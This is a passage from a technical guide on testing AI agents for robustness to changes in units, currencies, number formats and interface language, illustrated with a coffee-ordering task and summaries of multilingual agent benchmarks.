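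Rounding to more decimal places doesn't reliably help. With three, A's lot becomes 88.185 lb, which is just over 40 kg only because this figure happens to round up. Converting from pounds to kilograms is always exact, so a tester could use pounds in the base run. But a 90 lb lot then becomes 40.8233133 kg in the changed run, which no real shop would display.

It is easier to keep every lot's weight away from the limit. Rounding to whole pounds changes a weight by at most 227 grams, and rounding to two decimals changes it by at most about 2 grams. If A sold 41 kg, the page could show 90 lb, which the agent would convert back to 40.8 kg.

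The agent's own conversion factor may be rough too. At 0.45 kg to the pound, a lot of 88.5 lb converts to 39.8 kg, but it actually weighs 40.1 kg. At 2.2 lb to the kilogram, a lot of 88.1 lb converts to slightly over 40 kg, but it is actually 40 grams under. A tester who accepts these rough factors should avoid lots between 88 and 89 lb.

### Rules for changing a unit

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, set out rules for unit changes that suit most agent tests. Their benchmark gives a model a question about spreadsheets or other data files, and the model answers it by writing and running code. The researchers changed the files of questions with known answers and left the questions themselves alone. A unit change had to meet these conditions:

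- The original data states its unit, and the conversion is exact, as from kilograms to grams.
- Every value in the column changes, and so does the label that names the unit.
- The conversion uses a fixed factor, which rules out exchange rates.
- Rounding doesn't alter the order of the values or move one across a limit, and converting back confirms this.
- An agent that ignores the new unit gets a visibly different final answer.

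The final condition excludes tasks that have the same answer in any unit. An agent could answer "Which supplier sells the largest lot?" correctly without noticing that the unit had changed. The coffee order qualifies if only the offers change to pounds, but not if the request changes too.

Whoever makes the change must also write down a plausible misreading and its result. For the coffee order, that would be "the agent mistakes pounds for kilograms and orders from D". Doing this before the first run shows whether the task can reveal the error.

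A language model built the changed files. A second model worked out the answers to the original and changed versions without seeing the first model's claims. Human experts then reviewed the tasks and kept about 86% of them.

Only 15 of the 2,340 changed tasks in the finished benchmark involve unit changes. Shi and colleagues didn't aim for equal numbers of each type of change, because many of the original questions could only have been changed in invalid or unnatural ways.

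The researchers tested eight models on the 1,135 tasks whose correct answer stays the same after the change. They counted how often a model failed a changed task after solving the original. Averaged over the two sources of questions, the rate was 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 13.2% for GPT-5.5 and 37.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older open model. The rates are for agents working on files, but combine twelve kinds of change, including shuffled rows and misleading extra columns. Unit changes make up 1.3% of the tasks, so the rates are almost no evidence of how well agents handle units.

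The other half of the benchmark is relevant to missing unit labels. In these tasks, the researchers removed or contradicted information needed for the answer, so the model should decline to answer or ask for clarification. A model earned a full point for doing so with the right reason, and half a point for noticing the problem but answering anyway. GPT-5.5 did best, with 24% of the possible points. On tasks with contradictory values or two columns under one header, the eight models together earned less than 1%.

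In one of these tasks, two columns were both called "Total Score". GPT-5.5 noticed this but chose one based on a name that its software had generated to tell them apart. A column headed "Weight" with no unit is similarly ambiguous, and these results suggest that an agent will often guess the unit. A tester can include such a column and, as with ambiguous dates, pass the agent only if it asks for the unit or declines to answer.

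### Wrong by a power of ten

The clearest evidence of unit errors comes from tests that ask models single questions and give them no tools. In Atta-Duncan's word problems, Mistral Small 4 gave 265 answers that were wrong by a power of ten, of which 96 were off by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000.

The benchmark tested five open-weight systems, meaning that anyone can download the models. Two of the five were the same Qwen model at different levels of compression, so there were only four separate models. Mistral's errors depended heavily on the type of problem:

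| Problem | Number of problems | Correct | Wrong by a power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two volumes | 200 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Find the difference between two distances | 200 | 93.5% | 12 |
| Find the total length of several equal pieces | 300 | 44.3% | 158 |
| Find a part of a container's capacity | 300 | 61.0% | 95 |

In the two worst types, the model has to multiply a measured quantity by a plain number, as in the question about the 11 boards. An order can require the same step. If C sells its coffee as three bags of 15,000 g, the agent has to multiply and convert before comparing the total with 40 kg. A test should include an offer like this as well as one that states the total weight.

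Mistral Small 4 may have made these errors because it didn't write out its working. Its reasoning mode was off, and its typical answer to a converted problem was 11 tokens long, compared with 168 to 205 for the Qwen models. GPT-OSS-20B scored 97.1% using only 53 tokens, but its reasoning mode was on. Atta-Duncan didn't test whether longer working would have helped Mistral, so a tester should record the agent's reasoning setting and keep it the same in both runs.

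Checking an answer's format doesn't catch these errors. "3630 metres" is a valid number followed by a valid unit, so an order form would accept it.

The scoring program also rejected correct answers because of how their numbers were written. The prompt asked for a number and a unit but did not specify a notation. The program accepted 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10⁴, a more common way of writing the same value. On 1,000 problems with such numbers, it passed 0.5% of Mistral's answers and 1.7% of GPT-OSS's. After Atta-Duncan converted the rejected notation into the accepted one, the scores rose to 99.6% and 98.8%. The program had rejected between 638 and 991 correct answers from each system.

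A weight field can cause the same trouble if it accepts "45 kg" but not "45 kilograms". The tester should either state the accepted form next to the field or accept every reasonable one.

The results also show how many errors a test in one format can miss. With this correction, the five systems answered between 96.9% and 99.6% of the problems correctly in the original wording, but between 84.8% and 98.1% correctly in every version.

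Atta-Duncan tested whether disagreements between answers to the same question in several notations could warn of errors while an agent is working. The test used 120 problems, with three versions of each. Across all systems and settings, the answers disagreed 122 times, but the final answer was wrong in only one of these cases. Rewording the questions without changing the numbers led to 15 disagreements. The models were almost always right on these problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder ones.

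### Less familiar units and close comparisons

A model may need more computation for some measurement systems even when it answers correctly. *On Generalization Across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) varied the units in questions about real-world facts. According to Atta-Duncan's summary, it found that models need more computation while answering when the measurement system is underrepresented. An agent with a time or step limit could therefore fail in one unit and succeed in another without misreading anything. Testers can check for this by recording how many tokens and steps each run takes.

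Comparisons also get harder as the quantities get closer. Sasaki and colleagues measured this closeness as

margin = log₁₀(r₁ · s₁) − log₁₀(r₂ · s₂),

where r is the number and s is the size of its unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is about −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger.

The researchers looked closely at comparisons with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, where the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller. Against the 40 kg limit, D's 30 kg has a margin of −0.12 and C's 45 kg has a margin of 0.05. All four suppliers are therefore in this difficult range, although a 10 kg shortfall looks large to a person.

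Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be less accurate than those within one system, and metric lengths were generally easier than imperial ones. The models also tended to do better when the prompt spelled out "centimeter" instead of "cm". A tester who changes the unit should therefore spell out both units or abbreviate both.

### Conversions that need more than one factor

Prices by weight convert in the opposite direction from weights. C's 45 kg becomes 99.21 pounds, but its price of 22.00 euros per kilogram becomes 9.98 euros per pound. An agent that multiplies both by 2.2046 will wrongly price the coffee at 48.50 euros per pound.

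Converting temperatures also requires an offset. If the user wants a warehouse that stays below 25 °C, one kept at 68 °F (20 °C) is suitable, but an agent that ignores the unit will reject it. Temperature differences have no offset, so a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 18 °F, not 50 °F.

Some unit conversions reverse the ranking of options. Europeans often state a van's fuel consumption in litres per 100 km, where lower is better, and Americans state it in miles per gallon, where higher is better. An agent that always chooses the van with the lowest number will pick the most economical one on the European page and the least economical one on the American page. The correct van is the same in both runs, so the unchanged-outcome relation exposes the error.

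The same name can refer to different units. A US gallon is 3.785 litres and an imperial gallon is 4.546 litres. An American ton is 907 kg, about 9% less than a metric tonne. As with numeric dates, if the page doesn't show which unit applies, the agent should ask.

### Currency symbols, decimals and cents

Currency symbols are ambiguous. The dollar sign can stand for the currency of the United States, Canada, Australia, Hong Kong or Mexico, among others. ¥ can mean Japanese yen or Chinese yuan, and "kr" can mean the currency of Sweden, Norway or Denmark.

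Suppose C's page is Canadian and shows a price of $1,485. The tester has set a rate of 1.50 Canadian dollars to the euro, so this is 990 euros and C is still the correct choice. If the agent reads the price as US dollars, at a rate of 1.10 to the euro, it gets 1,350 euros and orders from A. The page should contain evidence of the currency, such as a Canadian address or the code CAD at the checkout. A version without this evidence can test whether the agent asks which currency is meant.

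Currencies also differ in their decimal places. Yen and South Korean won normally have none, euros have two, and Kuwaiti dinars have three. The three digits after the point in 1.250 euros therefore suggest that the point separates thousands, but 1.250 dinars could mean 1¼ dinars or 1,250 dinars. An agent that mistakes a thousands separator for a decimal mark gets no such clue from a price in dinars.

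Many programs store money as a whole number of the smallest unit, so 990 euros becomes 99000 cents, 990 yen stays 990, and 990 dinars becomes 990000. A wrapper or checker that always divides by 100 will turn 990 yen into 9.90. Traders also quote arabica coffee futures in US cents per pound, so a quotation of 250 means 2.50 dollars.

If a tool returns every price in cents and the agent takes them for euros, C still looks cheaper than A, so the agent orders correctly despite the mistake. The mistake shows up if only some of the amounts are in cents. Suppose the tool gives the lot prices in cents and the delivery charges in euros. A delivers free and C charges 300 euros, so A costs 1,250 euros in total and C costs 1,290, which makes A the correct choice. An agent that adds the numbers without converting them gets 125,000 for A and 99,300 for C, and orders from C. This is a case of mixed conventions,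 since each number is correct in its own unit.

### Exchange rates

Now suppose C is a Polish supplier and quotes its lot at 3,960 zloty, while the others quote in euros. At the test's rate of 4 zloty to the euro, this is 990 euros, so C is still the correct choice. An agent that ignores the currency compares 3,960 with A's 1,250 and orders from A.

Which prices the tester converts decides whether the test works:

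| Version of the task | Correct outcome | Outcome if the agent ignores the currency |
|---|---|---|
| Only C in zloty, at 3,960 | C | A |
| All four offers in zloty | C | C |
| All four offers in zloty, budget of 1,500 euros | C | No order |
| Only A in dinars, at 500 (2.50 euros to the dinar) | C | A |

When all four prices are in zloty, they keep their order, so the agent can choose correctly without converting anything. If the budget is in euros, the agent has to convert to compare the prices with it.

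An agent that multiplies by 4 instead of dividing gets 15,840 euros for C and also orders from A. The tester can't tell from the order alone whether the agent made this error or ignored the currency, so they should save the agent's calculations and messages.

Real exchange rates change daily, and a small change can alter the correct answer. Suppose supplier B could deliver on time for 980 euros. At 4.00 zloty to the euro, supplier C costs 990 euros, so B is cheaper. At 4.05, C costs 977.78 euros and is the correct choice. An agent using live rates for the base run on Monday and the changed run on Tuesday could choose different suppliers and be right both times.

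The tester has to put the fixed exchange rate where the agent can find it. The page or tool should show the direction of the rate, as in "1 EUR = 4.00 PLN", and whether a conversion fee applies. An agent with web access might look up the current rate instead, so the tester should instruct it to use the rate provided.

A wide gap between the prices is also sensible. With B late, C beats A at any rate above 3.17 zloty to the euro, so an agent using a slightly different rate still chooses correctly. If the checker also compares the amount in euros, it needs a small tolerance for rounding.

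### The currency a model assumes

People often leave out the currency when it seems obvious to them. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models choose the units a particular user would expect. The researchers showed models a picture and asked for a price, temperature, distance, speed or room size. The preceding conversation contained varying clues to the user's country, such as the name of a local shop. The test covered ten countries, and the researchers scored only the unit of the answer, not its value.

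Without any clues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in US dollars, and the other models behaved similarly. The models mostly used metric units for other quantities. They may default to dollars because dollars appear more often than other currencies in the text they learn from. The researchers searched a large text collection and found "USD" about 113 million times and all the other currencies in the study about 58 million times in total.

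After one clue, the models named the right country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. This gap is an average over all five kinds of question, so it is not an error rate for currencies, and the experiment doesn't establish that models keep answering in dollars after a clue points to another country.

The gap mostly closed for the bigger models when they were told to work out the user's background before answering. An agent's instructions could include the same step, but the experiment tested only single answers about pictures, without tools or orders.

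For the coffee order, a tester can leave the currency out of the budget. Suppose a user with a delivery address in Warsaw asks for 40 kg "for no more than 3,000". 3,000 zloty is 750 euros, and no suitable supplier is that cheap. An agent that assumes dollars or euros will order from C and overspend if the user means zloty. The address strongly suggests zloty but doesn't prove it, so the agent should decline or ask which currency the user means.

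### Choices between hotel rooms

Another experiment found that currency had little effect. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave three models 240 choices between two hotel rooms in Hong Kong. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and several extras. The models could answer only A or B, so the experiment tested single decisions, not agent runs.

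The researchers estimated from each model's choices how much more it would pay for each hotel room feature. They gave the prices first in Hong Kong dollars and then in US dollars, converted at a fixed rate of HK$1 to US$0.13. The estimates were mostly similar. Among the exceptions, GPT-4o put a more extreme value on access to the hotel club, and in one run Llama 3.3 70B preferred lower floors when the prices were in US dollars.

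This does not show that models convert currencies correctly. Both rooms in each choice were priced in the same currency, so a model could tell which was cheaper without converting. A model that considered only relative prices would also give similar answers, because the ratio between two prices is the same in either currency. The experiment is evidence against one simple error, mistaking US dollars for Hong Kong dollars. A difference of 400 Hong Kong dollars becomes 52 US dollars, and a model that read this as 52 Hong Kong dollars would have seemed willing to pay far more for the extras.

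The length of the descriptions mattered more than the currency. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the description of the hotel club, the models' estimated willingness to pay for it fell by about half. A longer, more flattering description of the harbour view nearly doubled its value for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. Several smaller models also tended to choose whichever room came first.

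When a task asks an agent to choose between suppliers' offers, a tester who changes the currency should keep the descriptions and the order of the offers identical in both runs. Otherwise the agent may switch suppliers because one now has a longer description, and the result will look like an error in handling the currency.

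## Interface language

Translating a page changes nearly every word the agent reads, while a new number format changes only a few characters. If an agent places an order correctly on an English page but fails on a Bengali one, it may have misread a label, a price or the user's request. To find out which, the tester has to control which text changes language.

### Four things to translate

A tester can translate four things separately:

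- the conversation, meaning the messages between the user and the agent;
- the tool descriptions;
- the text of the interface, such as labels and buttons;
- the stored values, such as product names, categories and order statuses in the database.

Translating the conversation, the tool descriptions or the interface should not change the stored order, but translating the stored values changes both the order and the correct tool call.

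Suppose the tool that orders the coffee has a field for the grind, which accepts "whole bean" or "ground", and the user wants whole beans. In a German version of the shop, the correct entry depends on how far the translation goes:

| What is in German | Correct entry | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and page labels | whole bean | whole bean |
| Also the tool description and the accepted values, with a wrapper that translates entries back | ganze Bohne | whole bean |
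| Everything, including the database | ganze Bohne | ganze Bohne |
| The tool description, but not the values the tool accepts | None that the agent can know | No order |

If everything is in German, the checker must also convert the expected value. If only the description is in German, the agent follows it, enters "ganze Bohne" ("whole bean") and gets an error. A tester can easily create this fault by translating all the text without changing the tool's code.

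Translation can also change what a search finds. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, machine-translated tasks on a simulated phone into ten languages. One task asks for events whose titles begin with "Research". Indonesian puts the main noun first, so "Research Meeting" would become "Rapat Penelitian", and a search for titles that begin with the Indonesian word for research would miss it. In the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions, "titles" was mistranslated as job titles, so Claude Opus 4.7 filtered by job title and found nothing.

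### Six websites in five languages

For *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six working websites: a shop, a discussion forum, a used-car marketplace, a railway booking site, a government portal and an airline. Each exists in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. The five versions of a site run on the same code, and each has its own database built from the same records.

Each site has 75 text tasks, for a total of 450 per language. Some ask for information, some require a change such as a booking, and some are impossible, in which case the correct answer is "N/A". A program lists the page's title, links and forms as text, and the agent can open a page, follow a link, submit a form or stop with an answer. The agent gets no image of the page in these tasks, so Urdu's right-to-left layout can't confuse it. Another 150 tasks per language include screenshots.

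A language model translated the labels, content and tasks, and native speakers reviewed the translations. Monjur and colleagues left identifiers, coupon codes, brand names and status codes unchanged. They also kept dates in ISO form, so the benchmark doesn't test date formats. The databases store numbers in Western digits, but the pages mostly show them in local numerals. Form fields accept either set of digits where the site supports it, so an agent can often type Western digits without penalty.

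Prices on three of the sites appear in the local currency, converted from dollars at a fixed rate for each language. The researchers recalculated every answer that depends on a price, as a converted-outcome relation requires. The checker converts numerals to one form before comparing answers.

This table gives each model's success rate on the text tasks in English and how many percentage points it lost in the other languages:

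| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.9% | −9.8 | −12.2 | −11.1 | −18.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.1% | −13.1 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −15.8 |
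| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | −16.0 | −11.6 | −12.7 | −34.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7% | −1.8 | 0.0 | −4.7 | −6.7 |

Seven of the eight models did worst in Amharic. The three commercial models scored almost the same in English, but Gemini scored 14 points higher than GPT-6 Luna in Urdu, so an English test would have been a poor guide to which of them to use. Gemma 3 4B's score fell little in other languages only because it could do so few of the tasks in English.

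The researchers ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, so the models could score higher than they did here. But more reasoning may not remove the gap to English. When Caciolai and colleagues raised one model's reasoning effort in three languages, the gap hardly shrank.

### Language, numerals and currency together

In one example from Monjur and colleagues, an agent shopping on the English site sets a price filter and buys a suitable item. On the Bengali site, it finds the right kind of product but skips the filter and buys one outside the price limit. The words, digits and currency all differ between the two runs, so the example doesn't show which of them caused the mistake.

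The airline site allows a partial check, because it keeps US dollars and Western numerals in every language. The table below gives the average loss over the four other languages, worked out from the scores for each site:

| Site | What changes | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Language | 8.0 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 16.3 |
| Railway | Language, currency, numerals | 4.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 17.7 |
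| Used cars | Language, currency, numerals | 3.7 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 27.0 |
| Shop | Language, currency, numerals | 4.0 | 27.3 | 36.3 | 40.3 |

Changing the language alone can cause a large drop in score. GPT-6 Luna lost twice as many points on the airline site, where only the language changed, as on the railway site, where the currency and digits changed too.

Three of the models' scores fell far more on the shop than on any other site. This may be partly because the shop is harder to search, with 2,565 products against only 497 cars on the used-car site, but Monjur and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Local currency and numerals are an unlikely explanation, because the railway and used-car sites have them too. The Amharic sites also use Western numerals throughout, and GPT-6 Luna still fell from 90.7% to 48.0% on the Amharic shop, about as far as on the Urdu one (44.0%).

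None of these comparisons measures the effect of numerals or currency, because each site has its own tasks. To measure it, a tester would run the same shop with English words and Bengali digits, with English words and prices in Bangladeshi taka, and with Bengali words, Western digits and dollars. The tester can request the first combination with the locale code en-u-nu-beng in any software that uses CLDR.

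Translated websites may also differ in how they interrupt the user. In a second experiment, each site showed a cookie notice and then an advertisement, both in the site's language, and the agent had to dismiss them. Gemini's success rate fell from 86.4% to 11.3% in English and from 82.7% to 20.9% in Bengali. With the interruptions, GPT-6 Luna also did slightly better in Bengali than in English (67.6% against 64.2%). If a tester compares two live sites and only one has a cookie notice, a difference in success rate may come from the notice instead of the language.

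### Translating one layer at a time

Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, translated separate parts of τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench that also has customers with faulty phones. They used Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino, and tested three agents. These are the average success rates:

| What was translated | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| Conversation | 61% |
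| Tool descriptions | 55% |
| Conversation, tool descriptions, policies and database content | 51% |

The figure for tool descriptions is misleading because it covers only two of the three agents. It appears to leave out Kimi-K2.5, which scored highest in English, at 75%. The other two, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, averaged about 56% in English, so translating the tool descriptions lowered their scores very little. The detailed results include Kimi-K2.5, which averaged 78% with translated descriptions, slightly more than in English.

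The loss under full translation is more reliable because that average covers all three agents, but some of it may come from translation errors. In 2,849 of 14,890 order items, the product's name in the customer's order differed from its name in the shop's catalogue. These errors affected only the retail tasks, where all three agents did worst under full translation. Qwen3-235B fell from 58% to 25% on those tasks. Nguyen and colleagues later corrected the names, but their results come from the uncorrected version.

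Another experiment mixed languages within one set of tools. All the tool descriptions were in English at first, then three were in Thai, then another three in Vietnamese, and so on up to five languages. The combined score of GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B fell from 68% with English descriptions to 55% with the full mixture, and most of the drop came with the first added language. However, the same two agents scored under 60% in the English baseline, which should be the same condition as this experiment's starting point, so the real drop may be only a few points.

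Partial translation also made the agents more likely to reply in the wrong language. When only the conversation was in the user's language, a language-detection program found that 75% to 82% of the agents' messages were in the expected language. When everything the agents read was translated, 92% to 98% were. The other messages were mostly in English and became more frequent as a conversation went on. In a format test, an agent that switches to English may also start writing prices and dates in English formats.

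### A complete Japanese version

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translates τ-bench into Japanese and adapts its setting to Japan. Japanese customers with Japanese addresses replace the American ones, Tokyo's Haneda airport replaces New York's JFK, and the clock uses Japanese time. *J-tau* converts prices at 150 yen to the dollar and rounds them to whole yen. It also translates the values that the tools accept, so an agent can cancel an order by giving the reason in Japanese. Only the tool names stay in English.

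Such a thorough conversion to a Japanese setting required changes to 27 of the 164 airline and retail tasks. In 24 of them, the researchers had to add the customer's name to the instructions, because a user ID in Latin letters doesn't show which Japanese characters the customer uses for their name. In another task, the customer lived between two airports, and no Japanese town lay midway between the airports that replaced them.

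The 114 telecom tasks needed no such changes. For these, Yano and colleagues also built a version with a Japanese conversation and English tools, including the descriptions, accepted values, responses and error messages. The table shows the success rates of six of the ten models that they tested this way:

| Model | All in English | All in Japanese | Japanese with English tools |
|---|---|---|---|
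| GLM-5.2 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.5% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.4% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.7% | 64.6% | 68.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 88.9% | 67.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.1% | 50.0% | 31.0% |

The strongest models did about equally well in all three versions. Others did much worse in Japanese, and English tools didn't make up the difference. Qwen3.5-9B did much worse with English tools, but its results varied so widely over three repetitions that the size of the difference is uncertain.

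Kimi-K3's loss came mostly from following one instruction too literally and had little to do with understanding Japanese. The original English prompt tells agents to produce valid JSON, a data format for programs. Given the Japanese translation of that prompt, Kimi-K3 often sent the customer JSON instead of ordinary sentences. Without the instruction, its score rose from 67.0% to 84.8%.

The simulated customer can also cause part of the drop in an agent's success rate, because translating the conversation changes the instructions for the model playing the customer. In the Japanese retail tasks, GLM-5.2 failed 36 of 342 runs because of the customer, which often ended the conversation too early. When the researchers gave the customer its general instructions in English and told it to speak Japanese, the customer caused 12 failures, and the agent's successes rose from 279 to 305. Testers should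 therefore read some failed conversations before blaming the agent.

### The right tool with an argument in the wrong language

Yano and colleagues also translated τ-bench into Japanese with Nguyen and colleagues' process, to see what a partial translation does. In one retail task, the customer wanted to cancel an order because they no longer needed it. GLM-5.2 chose the correct tool and gave the reason in Japanese, exactly as the tool's Japanese description listed it. But the tool's code accepted only the English phrase and returned an error that didn't name the accepted values. The agent repeated the call, got the same error and passed the customer to a human.

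This kind of failure was common. A language model sorted every failed retail run by cause, and the results for two agents were:

| Agent | Version | Successes | Failures caused by the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Everything in Japanese | 279 of 342 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Partial translation | 256 of 342 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Everything in Japanese | 291 of 342 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Partial translation | 236 of 342 | 56 |

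Yano and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the mismatch between Japanese descriptions and English values. However, Nguyen and colleagues describe a wrapper that should prevent such failures by translating an agent's entries back into English before the tool runs. Neither group explains the discrepancy. The wrapper may not work for a language it wasn't built for, or the Japanese version may not have used it fully. If it also failed in the original five languages, some of the retail losses in those languages would have the same cause.

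The agent did nothing wrong in this example, but agents also make such errors when the tool's description is clear. A German customer might ask for "ganze Bohnen" when the description says that the tool accepts "whole bean" or "ground". If the agent enters the customer's words, the order fails even though the agent understood the request and chose the right tool. The tester can distinguish the two cases by entering every value in the description by hand before testing the agent. If the tool accepts them all, a rejected value is the agent's mistake.

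Names cause a similar problem. In the partly translated shop, a customer gave the name Daiki Johnson in Japanese characters, but the database stored it in Latin letters, so the agent's search found nobody. The agent asked whether the English spelling was right, searched again and completed the task.

In the fully Japanese shop, a weaker model, Qwen3.5-4B, made an error that no translation would prevent. The customer gave her name as Sasaki Haruka, with the family name first, as is usual in Japan. The model entered Sasaki as the first name and Haruka as the last, and the search failed. The error is similar to swapping the day and month in a date.

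MLCL, the benchmark that translates only the user's request, focuses on errors in tool calls. According to Caciolai and colleagues, it attributes the performance loss in other languages to misunderstood requests and to argument values that don't match what the tool expects.

Over a whole task, errors other than wrong arguments may matter more. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to label the mistakes in their recorded conversations. Under full translation, the labels included 0.91 wrong arguments per 100 agent messages, and more than six each of missed actions and breaches of the shop's policy. But wrong arguments were 2.8 times as frequent as in English, while policy breaches were 1.3 times as frequent. The count of 0.91 covers all wrong arguments, not just those in the wrong language, and one wrong argument can be enough to lose an order.

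Training can reduce errors in other languages. Monjur and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 15 of the 75 text tasks from each website, in all five languages. At each step, the model proposed eight actions, and an action earned a reward only if it had the same effect as the one in the reference solution, such as submitting the same value in a form. An entry in the wrong language therefore earned nothing if it led to a different value. On the remaining tasks, both models improved by about 5%, and more in the other four languages than in English. The gain may come partly from familiarity with the websites, since the training and test tasks used the same ones. The researchers didn't count wrong arguments separately, so the effect on this error is unknown.

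### More reading and fewer changes

Agents may also work differently in another language. Caciolai and colleagues translated tasks from GAIA2, in which an agent uses the email, calendar, shopping and other apps of a simulated phone. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. All seven agents did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points on average. The share of tasks solved fell from 82.7% to 73.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 56.6% to 38.2% for Qwen 3.6 35B.

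The researchers compared the tool calls of three agents. In the other languages, a smaller share of the calls changed anything in the environment:

| Agent | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 28.1% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 29.3% | 28.0% |

Outside English, the agents spent more of their calls on reading, especially searching and listing products, and Caciolai and colleagues describe them as committing to changes later. GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more calls in total, while the other two made slightly fewer. These shifts are small and don't explain the errors by themselves. GPT-5.4's extra calls were no more common in the tasks it failed only outside English than in those it still solved.

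The results of the separate checks are more relevant to a format test. Each failed run counts under the first check it failed. Failures on numerical checks, such as the number of emails retrieved, changed by less than 0.4 points for all three agents. The increase in failures came almost entirely from runs with the wrong number of actions (5.3 to 10.6 points more) and from unsuitable replies (3.4 to 6.2 points more).

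This doesn't show that agents read foreign number formats correctly. The translators left timestamps and identifiers as they were, and a run that fails an earlier check never reaches the numerical one. The check on the number of actions is also strict. An agent that forgot to invite someone to a meeting, deleted the event and created it again correctly would fail, but it would pass if the tester compared only final states.

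Translation can also remove a detail that should make the agent stop and ask. In one task, a user with two American contacts asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US". In English, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the conflict and asked which one to delete. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, which have no articles and don't need to mark the plural, the request could mean one contact or several, and the agent deleted both in every run. Caciolai and colleagues count this as a translation fault. They estimate that such faults account for about 35% of Opus 4.7's overall loss, the agent's own errors for 55% and the checker for 10%.

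### One contract language or many

Designers of multilingual agents disagree about whether to localise the tool contract, which is everything the agent and the tool have to agree on: the descriptions, accepted values and error messages. Some keep the contract in one language, usually English, and translate only the conversation. Yano and colleagues point out that many real applications work this way. Others localise everything, as Yano and colleagues did in their main version.

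A single contract language is easier to maintain, and nobody has to check that a translated description still matches the code. The Japanese telecom results suggest that strong models lose almost no performance with English tools. Identifiers and standard forms also work the same for every customer.

Some results favour translation. Nguyen and colleagues found that agents kept to the user's language more reliably when everything was translated. In Chen's test with Chinese customers, conversations stalled less often with Chinese tool descriptions than with English ones, though the runs took place on different days. Qwen3.5-9B did better with Japanese tools, which hints that smaller models may benefit most from localised tools.

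The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The only direct comparison of the two designs in a complete Japanese setting covers telecom support, where customers mostly need help with phone settings. There is no such comparison for the retail tasks, where values in the wrong language did the most damage.

Mixing the two designs, with descriptions in one language and accepted values in another, gave the worst results. Nguyen and colleagues' wrapper is meant to avoid this by showing the agent a translated contract while keeping the stored values in English. It has the advantages of both designs as long as each value the agent sees translates back to exactly one value the tool accepts.

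A tester should use the tool contract that the agent will have in practice, or test both if the product's designers haven't decided yet. For amounts and dates, a contract in standard forms helps find the cause of an error. If the coffee shop's order tool accepts only 990.00, EUR and 2027-03-01, while the offers appear in German, the agent has to read German formats but never write them. If it fails with this contract, it probably misread the page or failed to convert what it read. If it fails only when the tool expects 990,00 and 01.03.2027, the problem is in writing the German formats.

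## Running the comparison and counting failures

One run in each format isn't enough, because an agent can fail a task it solved before under the same conditions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. An agent's score from a single run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Some variation remained even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. A two-point loss after a format change could therefore be noise.

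Scores on a single task can vary far more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

### The procedure

A tester can separate the effect of a format from this noise in five steps:

1. Before the first run, write down the correct outcomes, the number of runs per task and the way of counting failures.
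2. Run every task several times in the base format and equally often in the changed format. Reset the environment before each run, and mix the two formats in random order so that a model update or a busy server affects both.
3. Run the base format again, just as often, as a control.
4. Pair the results by task.
5. Report how many tasks changed result and in which direction, next to the same counts for the control.

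Five runs per task is a common choice, though it is too few to settle much about any one task.

### A hundred tasks in two formats

Suppose a tester has 100 tasks and one result for each task in each format. In British formats 80 tasks pass, and in German formats 78 do:

| | Passes in German formats | Fails in German formats |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in British formats** | 66 | 14 |
| **Fails in British formats** | 12 | 8 |

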